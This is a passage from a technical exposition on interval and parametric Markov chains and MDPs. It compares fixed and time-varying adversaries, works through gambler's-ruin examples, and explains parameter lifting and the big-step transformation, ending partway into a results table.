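Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017) had already proved this result for interval chains in formal verification, in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*. Under their wider reading of the model, a real system can split one state into several, each with its own probabilities inside the intervals. This leaves the extreme reachability probabilities unchanged, so an algorithm written for constant probabilities also gives correct bounds for changing ones.

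### What later work built on the equality

The algorithm of Sangalli and colleagues from the previous section searches only among fixed tables, but because of the equality, its results also hold against an adversary who reacts to the whole history.

Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak (2026) prove in *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* that the largest expected time to reach the target is finite exactly when the lower probability of reaching it is 1. For the failing machine with *p* of at least 0.001, the lower probability of ever failing is 1, and the largest expected time to failure is 1,000 steps. In the chain with two routes, the lower probability of failing is 0.55, so some admissible *q* makes the expected time to failure infinite.

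The corresponding statement for the smallest expected time is false. The counterexample has a state from which table *n* leads to the target with probability 1/*n*, to a dead end with probability 1/*n*², and otherwise back to the same state. The probability of reaching the target is *n*/(*n* + 1), which tends to 1 as *n* grows. Under the limiting table, the system never leaves the state, so the probability is 0. The upper probability is therefore 1, but no table attains it. Every table leaves some chance of never reaching the target, so even the smallest expected time is infinite. This cannot happen in an interval model, because each of its rows has only finitely many corners.

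### Discounted returns

For discounted returns, Grand-Clément proves the matching theorem that fixed and time-varying adversaries do equally well against a stationary policy. The uncertainty set must be closed, bounded and rectangular by state and action, but it need not be convex.

His proof again treats the adversary's problem as a decision process. Each state is a state-action pair of the original model, and the actions available there are the rows that the set allows for that pair. The controller's policy is fixed, so it only affects the transition probabilities. A discounted decision process of this kind has an optimal policy that always makes the same choice in the same state. The adversary therefore has an optimal policy that chooses the same row at every visit to a pair, which amounts to a fixed table.

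Discounting removes the adversary's advantage because it is equivalent to a random deadline. A discount factor of 6/7 has the same effect as continuing with probability 6/7 before each step, which allows six steps on average. The distribution of the remaining time is then the same however long the system has been in s. The adversary does best by moving to A at once, and a constant *q* = 0.9 achieves the maximum failure probability of 0.416. Under the known deadline of six steps, changing *q* at the right moment raised the failure probability by 0.119.

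The controller, too, can benefit from a fixed adversary, because it can learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the controller repeatedly picks one of two buttons, and the adversary decides which one leads to a reward. If the adversary must choose one button for the whole run, the controller can toss a coin the first time and be right from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees a return of 4.29. If the adversary can change the winning button every time, the controller can only keep tossing a coin, which gives 2.37.

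The set in this example is rectangular by state, but it contains only two tables and none of their mixtures. If the adversary may also fix a table under which each button wins half the time, the controller has nothing to learn, and the guarantee against a fixed adversary drops to 2.37 as well. Interval MDPs contain all such mixtures, so a controller maximising a discounted return over an infinite horizon has the same guarantee against a fixed adversary as against a time-varying one.

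### A deadline as a hidden link

The loss over a bounded horizon and the loss from a coupled set have the same cause. Grand-Clément distinguishes two models of a problem with a time limit. In one, the system may return to the same states, and in the other it enters a new copy of the state space at each step. With copies, "in s with six steps left" and "in s with five steps left" are different states. Each copy has its own row, so a fixed adversary can give each row a different *q*. It can then follow the plan of waiting four times and moving once, which reaches 0.705.

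If *q* is constant, all these copies share one value. In the model with copies, this constraint gives a coupled set, and the recursion computes the bounds for its rectangular extension. The same happens whenever a question requires remembering something besides the present state, because the usual method makes a separate copy of each state for every possible content of the memory.

Course slides from the PRISM project show that this can change a controller's decision as well as the bound. The controller's objective is to be in the goal state after exactly two steps. Choosing action *a* twice succeeds with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the values of one transition probability at the two steps, both between 0.4 and 0.6. Choosing action *b* twice succeeds with probability 0.2. The recursion sets *p*₁ to 0.4 and *p*₂ to 0.6, which gives 0.16 for *a*, so the controller chooses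 *b*. If the probability is constant, the worst case for *a* is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so *a* is the better choice.

These numbers can arise without a deadline. Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a junction with probability *p*, again between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise turns right. It must visit the left room and then the right room, and a wrong turn ruins the delivery. Verification software would make two copies of the junction, one for before the first visit and one for after. The recursion again gives a lower bound of 0.16 on the probability of success, although a constant *p* guarantees at least 0.24.

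This also settles an apparent conflict between two sources. Weininger and colleagues prove that fixed and time-varying adversaries are equally strong for a wide class of goals over infinite runs, such as visiting a charging station repeatedly without ever entering a hazard. The PRISM slides warn that for such goals the usual method gives only a conservative bound for a fixed unknown value. Both are right, because Weininger and colleagues state their result for the model after the copying, where a fixed adversary may choose a different value for each copy of the junction, although the real junction has only one.

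### What the adversary sees before choosing

For coupled sets, the adversary's power also depends on what it knows when it chooses. Grand-Clément distinguishes three adversaries that pick a new table from the set at every step. The best-informed sees the present state and the controller's action. The second sees the state but chooses before the controller acts. The least informed chooses before seeing the present state, knowing only the earlier states and actions.

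An adversary that sees the state and the action is exactly as powerful as one that chooses from the set's rectangular extension by state and action. If it sees only the state, the same holds for the extension by state. Only one state's rows matter at each step, so an adversary that knows the state can pick the table with the worst rows for that state. It can ignore the other rows because it will choose again before the system uses them, so the links between rows of different states no longer restrict it. If the set is already rectangular by state, seeing the state gives the adversary no advantage, because it could choose the worst rows for every state in advance.

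An adversary who chooses before seeing the state is between a fixed adversary and the rectangular extension in strength. In Grand-Clément's example of the alternating adversary, the next state is state 0 with probability λ and state 1 otherwise, whatever the present state. Both rows of the transition table are therefore identical, so the adversary cannot choose them separately. The controller has no choices and receives a reward of 1 whenever the state stays the same, so the adversary tries to make the state change at every step. The table below gives the lowest return the adversary can force with a discount factor of 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10.

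| Adversary | Start in state 0 | Start decided by a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state, then chooses λ | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses λ before seeing the state | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fixes λ for the whole run | 4.99 | 5.00 |

If the system starts in state 0, the adversary can alternate between λ = 0 and λ = 1. Each move is certain, so the adversary always knows the state without observing it, and the state changes at every step. If the start is random, the adversary has to guess at the first step, and the state stays the same with probability 0.5. The adversary knows the state from then on. With a fixed λ, the best it can do is make staying and changing about equally likely.

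In general, the transitions are not certain, so an adversary at this level has to work with a belief, a probability for each state the system may now be in. Grand-Clément shows that the adversary's problem is a partially observable decision process, in which the decision-maker receives only incomplete information about the state. The best choice depends only on the belief, which is the row the adversary chose for the previous state and action.

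A controller facing this adversary may need a policy that changes over time. In another of his examples, only the first state is uncertain to the adversary, and the controller should randomise differently at the first step than later. The best time-dependent policy guarantees 5/16 = 0.3125, compared with 0.3 for the best stationary policy.

### When the simpler adversary is too strong

The appropriate adversary depends on where the intervals come from. Weininger and colleagues point out that a confidence interval from data surrounds one true probability, which is unknown but constant. When an interval comes from merging many states into one, the probability may change between visits, because the system may be in a different one of the original states each time. A time-varying adversary is then the right model, and the extra width it gives the bounds is not an artefact.

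If the transition probabilities are constant but unknown, a time-varying adversary still gives valid bounds, because it can also make constant choices. For an interval model, the bounds on the probability of ever reaching a target are also exact. With a time limit, a bound is exact if the recursion picks the same row for each state in every round, because those rows form one fixed table. The lower bound of 0.469 meets this condition.

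The recursion lets the rows change from step to step, so it gives only an outer bound on the worst case for a constant table. Trying a few constant tables gives an inner bound, since the worst case is at least as bad as any of them. In the chain with two routes, a single trial with *q* = 0.35 gives 0.585 and the recursion gives 0.705, so the true upper bound for a constant *q* lies between them. Finding it exactly means maximising a polynomial of degree five in *q*. With many uncertain rows and a long horizon, the polynomial has many variables and a high degree, and the PRISM slides describe the case with constant rows as hard to compute.

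A longer horizon closes the gap only if the rows are independent. In the earlier two-state example, where both states share one constant *x* between 0 and 1, the gap never closes.

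## A random walk whose unknown bias cancels out

A gambler bets one euro a toss on a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability *p* between 0.45 and 0.55. She bets on heads when she holds an odd number of euros and on tails when she holds an even number. She starts with *m* euros and stops when she has 2*m* or nothing. Her holdings form a random walk on the positions 0 to 2*m* that steps up with probability *p* from odd positions and 1 − *p* from even ones. The target is 2*m*, and there is no time limit.

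If *m* is even, the walker reaches the target with probability exactly 0.5, whatever *p* is. An interval model of the same walk lets each position have its own step-up probability anywhere in [0.45, 0.55]. Its bounds on the probability of reaching the target are about 0.12 and 0.88 for *m* = 10, and 0.02 and 0.98 for *m* = 20.

The case *m* = 2 can be worked out by hand. From position 2 she bets first on tails and then on heads, so she wins two tosses in a row with probability (1 − *p*)*p*. She loses two in a row with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is the same. Otherwise she is back at 2 and the game starts again. A bias towards heads lowers her chance of winning a toss at even positions by as much as it raises it at odd ones.

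### The hitting formula

For larger *m*, let *u*ᵢ be the probability of stepping up from position *i*, and let *h*(*i*) be the probability of reaching 2*m* before 0 from there. Then *h*(0) = 0, *h*(2*m*) = 1, and in between

*h*(*i*) = *u*ᵢ *h*(*i* + 1) + (1 − *u*ᵢ) *h*(*i* − 1)

Splitting the left side into *u*ᵢ*h*(*i*) + (1 − *u*ᵢ)*h*(*i*) and rearranging gives

*h*(*i* + 1) − *h*(*i*) = *r*ᵢ [*h*(*i*) − *h*(*i* − 1)], where *r*ᵢ = (1 − *u*ᵢ)/*u*ᵢ

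Each increase in *h* is therefore *r*ᵢ times the one before it. If the first increase is *d*, the next ones are *r*₁*d*, *r*₁*r*₂*d* and so on. Write S(*k*) for the sum of the first *k* terms of 1 + *r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + …, so that *h*(*k*) = *d* S(*k*). Since *h*(2*m*) = 1, *d* must be 1/S(2*m*), and the probability of success from the middle is

*h*(*m*) = S(*m*)/S(2*m*)

In *Conditional gambler's ruin problem with arbitrary winning and losing probabilities with applications* (2018), Lorek and Markowski trace this formula to Parzen in 1962. *Once-excited random walks on general trees* (2026) derives it from the same difference equation, written for the probability of ruin.

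For the gambler, *r*ᵢ is *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p* at odd positions and 1/*r* at even ones. The products alternate between 1 and *r*, so S(*k*) = (*k*/2)(1 + *r*) for even *k*. The factor 1 + *r* cancels in S(*m*)/S(2*m*), leaving 0.5.

If *m* is odd, one term does not cancel and the probability is 0.5 + (2*p* − 1)/(2*m*). For *m* = 11, it is between 0.495 and 0.505. A time limit would also make the probability depend slightly on *p*, because *p* affects how long the game lasts. For *m* = 10, the game lasts 25/(*p*(1 − *p*)) tosses on average, which is between 100 and 101.

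### Separate intervals at every position

The interval model replaces the one coin with a separate coin for each position. *h* rises with the position, so an adversary who wants the gambler to succeed sets every step-up probability to 0.55. That means a coin with *p* = 0.55 at odd positions and one with *p* = 0.45 at even ones. Every *r*ᵢ is then 9/11, and the last *m* terms of S(2*m*) are (9/11)ᵐ times the first *m*. The upper bound is therefore

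1/(1 + (9/11)ᵐ)

An adversary who wants her to fail sets every step-up probability to 0.45, which gives the lower bound 1/(1 + (11/9)ᵐ).

| *m* | True probability | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Average number of tosses at either bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.599 | 0.198 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.691 | 0.381 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.763 | 76 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 193 |
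| 30 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 299 |

The number of tosses comes from Lorek and Markowski's formula for the length of the game. At first the width grows by about 0.1 for each extra euro of distance, and by *m* = 20 the bounds are vacuous. Narrowing the intervals only postpones this. With [0.495, 0.505] at every position, the bounds at *m* = 100 are again 0.12 and 0.88. Estimating a probability near 0.5 to within 0.005 instead of 0.05 takes about 38,000 observations instead of 385. A hundred times the data therefore gives the same bounds at ten times the distance, but none of that data is needed if one knows that there is a single coin.

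The links can also be used before the intervals replace *p*, as in Heck and colleagues' big-step transformation, which merges successive transitions that depend on the same parameter. Merging the gambler's tosses in pairs gives a walk on the even positions that moves up or down by two with probability *p*(1 − *p*) each. This product lies between 0.2475 and 0.25 over the range of *p*, and the interval recursion on the merged walk gives bounds of 0.487 and 0.513 for *m* = 10. Also removing the pairs of tosses that leave her where she was makes the probability of moving up exactly 0.5, so the bounds coincide.

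### Always betting on heads

Now suppose the gambler always bets on heads, so the walk steps up with probability *p* from every position. She succeeds with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵐ), which rises with *p*. For *m* = 10, it is 0.119 at *p* = 0.45 and 0.881 at *p* = 0.55, the same as the interval bounds, so knowing that there is only one coin does not narrow them. The width of 0.763 comes from her uncertainty about the coin's bias, since both values of *p* fit what she knows.

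The two games have the same intervals and the same interval bounds, but different true ranges. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the intervals or the bounds how much of the width is an artefact.

### When dropping the links costs something

When the gambler always bets on heads, an adversary maximizing her chance of success chooses *p* = 0.55 at every position. When she switches sides, the same adversary chooses 0.55 at odd positions and 0.45 at even ones, but no single coin has both values. An interval bound is therefore exact if the adversary's best choice is the same extreme of the parameter in every state, and too wide if its best choices are opposite extremes in states that the system can visit.

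The recursion does not account for this conflict because it uses the rectangular extension. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) makes the same extension by giving each state its own copy of every parameter, and *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the step as renaming each shared parameter. If all the copies of each parameter end up with the same value, the original model can also use that value, so the bound is exact.

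If they don't, the loss can be computed from the upper bounds. When the adversary has to use one *p* throughout, each visit to a position where this *p* is the wrong extreme lowers the probability by the difference between the best average of the neighbours' bounds and their average under *p*. The gap at the start is the expected sum of these losses over all visits. For *m* = 2, the upper bounds at positions 1 and 3 are 0.329 and 0.820. With *p* = 0.55, the gambler steps up from position 2 with probability 0.45 instead of 0.55, which loses 0.1 × (0.820 − 0.329) = 0.049 per visit. She is at position 2 about 2.02 times on average, counting the start, so the total loss is 0.099, which is the gap between the upper bound of 0.599 and the probability of 0.5 under a single *p*.

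How much too wide the interval bounds are depends on how many positions conflict and how often the walk visits them. Suppose the gambler bets on heads everywhere except at the starting position, where she bets on tails, and *m* = 10. Reversing this one position out of nineteen changes the exponent in the formula from 10 to 8, and the true range becomes 0.167 to 0.833. The interval bounds of 0.119 and 0.881 are only slightly too wide. If she reverses her bet at every second position, almost the entire width of the interval bounds is an artefact.

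After running the recursion, an analyst can check for conflicts by testing whether one parameter value produces all the rows the recursion picked. Checking beforehand requires knowing whether a larger *p* moves the system towards better or worse successors, which means comparing the reachability probabilities of states. Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025) use such a comparison in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* to decide whether the overall probability is monotone in a parameter, meaning that it only rises or only falls as the parameter grows.

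The interval bound can be loose even when the true probability is monotone in *p*. For odd *m*, the gambler's true probability rises with *p*, yet at *m* = 11 the interval bounds are 0.099 and 0.901, against a true range of 0.495 to 0.505. Because the probability is monotone, two ordinary calculations, at *p* = 0.45 and *p* = 0.55, give the exact range without the recursion. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (2019) points out that if the probability is monotone in all parameters, a single instance of the chain gives the optimum, but it also shows that proving monotonicity is in general as hard as finding suitable parameter values. For a model with few parameters, one can instead split the range of *p* into pieces and bound each separately, as the next section explains.

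A controller can sometimes choose its actions so that an unknown parameter cancels out. In an example from Grand-Clément, the system starts in one of two states with equal probability and the controller acts once. In the first state, the best action has an average reward of 1 − *p*. In the second, the controller can take a safe 0 or a gamble that gives 1 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, which averages 2*p* − 1. The parameter *p* can be anywhere in [0, 1]. If each state has its own parameter, the adversary sets *p* to 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and the controller can guarantee no more than 0. If the states share *p*, the controller can take the gamble with probability 0.5. The average reward is then 0.5 × [(1 − *p*) + 0.5 × (2*p* − 1)] = 0.25 for every *p*.

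### A coin that changes during the game

So far *p* has been constant. Suppose instead that a croupier can swap coins before each toss, after seeing how much the gambler holds. To help her, the croupier uses the 0.55 coin when she bets on heads and the 0.45 coin when she bets on tails. She then wins every toss with probability 0.55, and her probability of success for *m* = 10 is 0.881. To ruin her, the croupier does the reverse, which lowers her probability of success to 0.119. The croupier can therefore reach both interval bounds, as expected from the theorem on adversaries who see the state.

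The croupier doesn't need to see her holdings. Each toss changes them by one euro, so if she starts with an even number of euros, she has an even number before every odd-numbered toss. Alternating the two coins on successive tosses therefore has the same effect as watching her holdings. This is much like the adversary in the previous section, who alternates between two tables.

The gambler's probability of success depends on how *p* changes between the two tosses of a pair. Suppose the heads probability is *a* at the first toss, when she bets on tails, and *b* at the second, when she bets on heads. She gains two euros with probability (1 − *a*)*b* and loses two with probability *a*(1 − *b*), so her average gain per pair is 2(*b* − *a*). She ends with either 2*m* or nothing, so her probability of success is 0.5 plus her average total gain divided by 2*m*. With *a* = 0.45 and *b* = 0.55, she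 gains an average of 0.2 euros per pair. An average game has 76 tosses, or 38 pairs, so her average total gain is about 7.6 euros and her probability of success is 0.5 + 7.6/20 = 0.88, the upper bound.

If *p* is constant, each pair gains nothing. If *p* moves slowly, the gains stay small, because the changes within pairs add up to at most the total movement of *p*. If the coin wears so that *p* falls from 0.55 to 0.45 over the game without ever rising, the probability of success changes by at most 0.1/*m*, or 0.01 for *m* = 10. If the croupier draws a coin at random before each toss, regardless of her bet, the probability of success doesn't change, because each toss has the same average probability of heads.

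| Behaviour of the coin, for *m* = 10 | Lowest probability of success | Highest probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, anywhere in [0.45, 0.55] | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Drawn at random for each toss, regardless of the bet | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Moves in one direction within [0.45, 0.55] | at least 0.490 | at most 0.510 |
| Adversary picks from [0.49, 0.51] at each toss | 0.401 | 0.599 |
| Adversary picks from [0.45, 0.55] at each toss | 0.119 | 0.881 |

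Even a small freedom to react widens the range considerably over long distances. If the croupier can vary *p* only between 0.49 and 0.51, the range is 0.40 to 0.60 at *m* = 10, but 0.31 to 0.69 at *m* = 20. An analyst who uses a shared parameter to narrow a bound therefore needs reason to believe that the parameter is constant, changes slowly, or at least varies independently of the state and the time step.

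## A Markov chain whose states share parameters

The gambler's walk is a parametric Markov chain, which means its transition probabilities are functions of shared unknown parameters. Its only parameter is *p*, and a simple formula gives the gambler's probability of success for every value of *p*. Most parametric chains have no formula this simple. A program can derive a formula by removing the states one at a time, but the result is a fraction of two polynomials that can become exponentially large. The usual approach is instead to run the interval recursion on small pieces of the parameters' range.

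*The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the use of such chains with Knuth and Yao's method of imitating a die with repeated coin tosses. With a fair coin, every face has probability 1/6. With two unfair coins tossed alternately, one landing heads with probability 2/5 and the other with 7/10, a two has probability only 1/10. Suppose an engineer needs a two with probability above 3/20. One good guess is enough to find coins that achieve this. Proving that every coin with a heads probability between 2/5 and 3/5 achieves it, which is called verification, requires bounds because the proof must cover infinitely many values at once.

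### Three states in a row

Heck and colleagues explain the method with a chain that has a single path to the target, through three states. The system moves on from the first state with probability *p*, from the second with probability 1 − *p* and from the third with probability *q*. If it doesn't move on, it falls into a dead end. The parameter *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and *q* between 0.6 and 0.7.

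The probability of reaching the target is *p*(1 − *p*)*q*. Its maximum is 0.175, at *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.7. The interval chain has the ranges [0.3, 0.6], [0.4, 0.7] and [0.6, 0.7] along the path, and the adversary takes the upper end of each, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294. No single value of *p* allows this combination, because the 0.6 in the first state requires *p* = 0.6 and the 0.7 in the second requires *p* = 0.3. *q* causes no conflict because it occurs only once.

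If the engineer must show that the probability stays below 0.2, the claim is true, but the interval chain cannot confirm it.

### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting confirms the claim by splitting regions, which are boxes with one range for each parameter. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues introduced the method in 2016, in an earlier paper also called *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*. For a given region, it replaces every transition probability with the range of values it takes there, and the recursion then bounds the reachability probability. If the whole bound lies on the right side of the threshold, the claim holds throughout the region, and if it lies entirely on the wrong side, the claim fails throughout. Otherwise the program cuts the region into smaller ones and repeats the calculation for each. Every parameter value belongs to at least one piece, so the lowest and highest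 bounds over all the pieces are valid for the original region.

In the example, Heck and colleagues first cut the range of *p* at 0.4. On the left piece, the upper bound falls to 0.196, which is enough to settle it. On the right piece, the bound falls only to 0.252. That piece must be split into at least three, and the table shows cuts at 0.47 and 0.53.

| Range of *p* | Upper bound | Result for the threshold 0.2 |
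|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.294 | undecided |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.196 | proved |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.252 | undecided |
| 0.40 to 0.47 | 0.197 | proved |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.197 | proved |
| 0.53 to 0.60 | 0.197 | proved |

The proof takes six interval chains, two of which are wasted. A program that always halves the undecided piece would need nine, because each half of [0.4, 0.6] gives 0.21.

Splitting works because it limits how far the adversary's choices can differ. On a piece from *a* to *b*, the first two states contribute at most *b*(1 − *a*), while using *p* = *b* in both states contributes *b*(1 − *b*). The excess is therefore at most *b*(*b* − *a*), which shrinks in proportion to the width of the piece. The procedure ends unless the threshold equals the true maximum, but it takes longer the closer the two are. For a threshold of 0.176, the pieces near *p* = 0.5 must be about 0.003 wide.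 If the claim is false, finding one parameter value that violates it ends the search, so programs test values as they go.

The 2016 version of the method used an ordinary MDP in place of the interval chain. In every state, the adversary chooses between the lowest and highest value of each parameter. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), a survey, notes that this MDP is in effect an interval chain. However, the MDP requires that each transition probability be monotone in the parameters and that none be zero in one part of the region and positive in another. Heck and colleagues drop both conditions by working with intervals directly and removing end components as described earlier.

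Using intervals also avoids listing many actions. When *n* successors of one state have probabilities that depend on *n* − 1 parameters, the MDP needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ actions, one for each combination of the parameters' extreme values. In a test by Heck and colleagues, the MDP version took 126 seconds for *n* = 23 and ran out of memory at *n* = 24. The interval version, which can use a sorting rule instead of listing actions, took about 0.04 seconds at every size up to *n* = 32.

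### A vacuous bound that one split repairs

Splitting can remove an end component. Heck and colleagues give a chain that behaves like the first section's two-state example with one shared parameter *p* in [0, 1]. The system moves to the target from A with probability *p* and from B with probability 1 − *p*. For every *p*, it eventually reaches the target with probability 1, but the interval bounds are [0, 1] because the adversary can trap the system between A and B.

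If the range is cut at 0.5, *p* is at most 0.5 on the left piece, so the system leaves B for the target with probability at least 0.5 at every visit. On the right piece, the same is true of A. The adversary can no longer trap the system, so both pieces give a bound of exactly 1.

Splitting the range of *p* only partly fixes the bound when there is a time limit. Over ten steps, the adversary on either piece can still set the probability of reaching the target from one state to zero. The system visits the other state five times, with a success probability of at least 0.5 each time, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969. The true minimum is 0.999, at *p* = 0.5. One split raises the ten-step bound from 0 to 0.969, and further splits close most of the remaining gap.

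### Splitting the range of the gambler's coin

The gambler who switches sides succeeds with probability 0.5 for every *p*, while the interval bounds at *m* = 20 are 0.018 and 0.982. On a piece from *a* to *b*, an adversary who wants her to succeed uses *b* where she bets on heads and *a* where she bets on tails. The hitting formula then gives the upper bound

1/(1 + ρ^(*m*/2)), where ρ = *a*(1 − *b*) / (*b*(1 − *a*))

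and the lower bound is 1 minus this. The table shows the widest bounds over all pieces when the range from 0.45 to 0.55 is cut evenly.

| Number of pieces | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0.691 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.599 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.510 |

With ten pieces the bounds are about 0.40 and 0.60. The number of pieces needed for a given width grows in proportion to the distance, so at *m* = 100 the same bounds require 50 pieces. For a single parameter this takes little compute, because each piece requires one run of the recursion.

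Splitting a parameter's range also limits an adversary who changes the parameter over time. In the chain with a quick and a slow route to failure, the upper bound for six steps was 0.705, while no constant *q* gave more than 0.585. Cutting the range of *q*, which is 0 to 0.9, into nine equal pieces lowers the upper bound to 0.594, because within a piece the adversary can move *q* by only 0.1 as the deadline approaches. Parameter lifting therefore restores the link between time steps as well as between states, at least approximately.

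*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) uses parameter lifting for time limits in Markov automata, which combine the choices of an MDP with random waiting times. It first replaces continuous time with short steps, then applies parameter lifting. As in the gambler's game, the error from dropping the links shrinks as the extreme values of the transition probabilities move closer together.

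### Many parameters

The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of parameters, because each added parameter multiplies the number of boxes. Dividing each parameter's range into ten pieces produces 100 boxes for two parameters and 100,000 for five. The 2016 version halved the range of every parameter at each split, so a single round of splitting produces 2ⁿ boxes for *n* parameters, or 262,144 for 18 parameters.

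Much of this work is wasted. In the three-state example, splitting the range of *q* doesn't help, because *q* occurs in only one state and the adversary's best choice for it is always 0.7. Later versions of the method choose which parameters to split. Heck and colleagues split four at a time, which gives 16 new boxes, and report that changing the number of parameters split made little difference in preliminary tests. If the reachability probability is monotone in a parameter, one can fix that parameter at its extremes instead of splitting it.

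Even so, the number of pieces can grow too large to handle. One of Heck and colleagues' test models is a non-repudiation protocol, which is meant to stop either party to an exchange from denying that it took part. With five parameters in [0, 1], their program needed 1,194,257 pieces and 74 seconds to prove a bound 10 per cent above the best known value. With ten parameters, it ran out of memory.

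Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Reachability bounds for an interval chain can be computed in polynomial time. For a parametric chain, deciding whether some parameter value makes the probability at least 0.2 is complete for the class ∃R, the existential theory of the reals, so it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. Problems in ∃R can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but the class contains all of NP, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely. Verifying that the probability stays below 0.2 for every parameter value is the complementary problem, which is complete for co-∃R.

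Junges and colleagues show completeness for questions of the form "at least" and "at most", but only NP-hardness for strict comparisons such as "more than". The number of parameters matters far more than the type of comparison. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, lists the problem for chains as solvable in polynomial time when the number of parameters is fixed.

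An interval chain can have thousands of unknown probabilities and remain easy to solve, because each unknown affects only one state. The difficulty comes from many parameters that several states share, and it remains even without loops. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of problems of this difficulty, includes parametric chains that never visit a state twice, with the threshold 1/2. Such a chain finishes within as many steps as it has states, so a time limit of that length does not change the answer, and bounded reachability is just as hard in general.

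### Merging steps before taking intervals

An analyst can also reduce the number of pieces by changing the chain before replacing its parameters with intervals. In the three-state example, the system gets through the first two states with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25 for *p* between 0.3 and 0.6. A single transition with that interval can replace the two steps. The upper bound is then 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, which is exact and takes one interval chain to compute instead of six.

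The big-step transformation of Heck and colleagues does this automatically, and merging the gambler's tosses in pairs was an example of it. Starting from some state, the program collects a loop-free stretch of the chain whose transition probabilities are constant or depend on one parameter *p*. It computes the probability of leaving the stretch at each exit, which is a polynomial in *p*. It then adds direct transitions from the state to the exits, called shortcuts, with these polynomials as probabilities.

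A second operation, called grouping, moves parameters ahead of constant probabilities. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a commuter who chooses between a bike and a bus. The bike arrives on time only when the wind is favourable, which is half the time. The bus arrives on time with probability 0.4 in any wind. The commuter takes the bike with probability *p*, regardless of the wind, and *p* can be anywhere in [0, 1].

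If the chain determines the wind first, the choice of vehicle occurs in two states. The adversary sends the commuter by bus when the wind is good and by bike when it is bad, so the lower bound is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The shortcuts to "bike, good wind" and "bike, bad wind" both have probability 0.5*p*. Grouping routes them through one new state, which is entered with probability *p* and leads to the two bike states with probability 0.5 each. The commuter now chooses before learning the wind. The chance of arriving on time is 0.5*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), and the lower bound becomes 0.4, the true minimum.

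### Can merging make the bounds worse?

Heck and colleagues state a theorem that the transformation never widens the bounds, for any region. When the stretch has two exits, this holds because each value in one shortcut's interval comes from a single *p* in the region, and the other exit receives the remaining probability. The original system can therefore produce every row of the merged chain, and the unmerged interval chain allowed all of these rows and others.

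The argument is weaker with more exits, because giving each exit its own interval loses the dependencies between the probabilities of a state's successors. Suppose a fair coin sends the system to one of two rooms, and in each room a coin with heads probability *p* decides between two doors. Both doors of the first room lead to the target, and neither door of the second does. The original interval chain gives a probability of exactly 0.5 of reaching the target. With shortcuts straight to the four doors and *p* in [0, 1], every door has the interval [0, 0.5], so the adversary can send all or none of the probability to the first room's doors, and the bounds widen to [0, 1].

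Grouping repairs this case because it puts the toss of the *p*-coin first and leaves the choice of room at even odds. But it only joins shortcuts whose probabilities are constant multiples of each other, so it may not repair every such case. An analyst can guard against wider bounds by computing the bounds for both chains and taking the overlap of the two intervals, which is valid because both intervals are.

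The transformation never changes the order in which parameters occur along a path, because reordering them can make things worse. One of Heck and colleagues' examples amounts to tossing two coins and reaching the target if they land the same way. The first coin's heads probability *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the second's, *q*, is between 0.6 and 0.7. The true probability of reaching the target, *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), is between 0.34 and 0.50.

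| Order of tosses | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| *p*-coin first | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| *q*-coin first | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The coin tossed second occurs in two states, one for each result of the first toss, and the adversary can choose its heads probability separately in each. This widens the bounds less when the second coin's range is narrow. Swapping the two coins' ranges reverses which order is better, so no fixed rule for reordering improves the bounds on every region. Here too, the overlap of the bounds from both orders is valid, but Heck and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

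### How it performs

Heck and colleagues built their method into Storm, a program for analysing probabilistic models, and ran it with and without the big-step transformation. Each run was limited to one processor core, 32 gigabytes of memory and one hour. Some of the chains describe protocols and circuits. Others come from controllers that cannot fully observe their surroundings. In these chains, the parameters are the controller's action probabilities, which must be the same in all situations it cannot tell apart.

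They tested each chain on five regions. To set a demanding threshold, they first ran gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that most improves the result. They then used the program to try to prove that no parameter value beats the best result found by more than a small margin, which ranged from 10 per cent to 0.001 per cent. They left out false claims because gradient descent deals with those quickly. The results therefore measure how fast the method proves claims that are only just true.

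The table shows selected results for the smallest margin. "Herman" is a protocol that lets a ring of processes recover from errors. Its question is about an expected cost, which the method also handles. "Nand" is a circuit that uses redundant copies to tolerate faults.

| Chain | Parameters | Range of each parameter | Without merging | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
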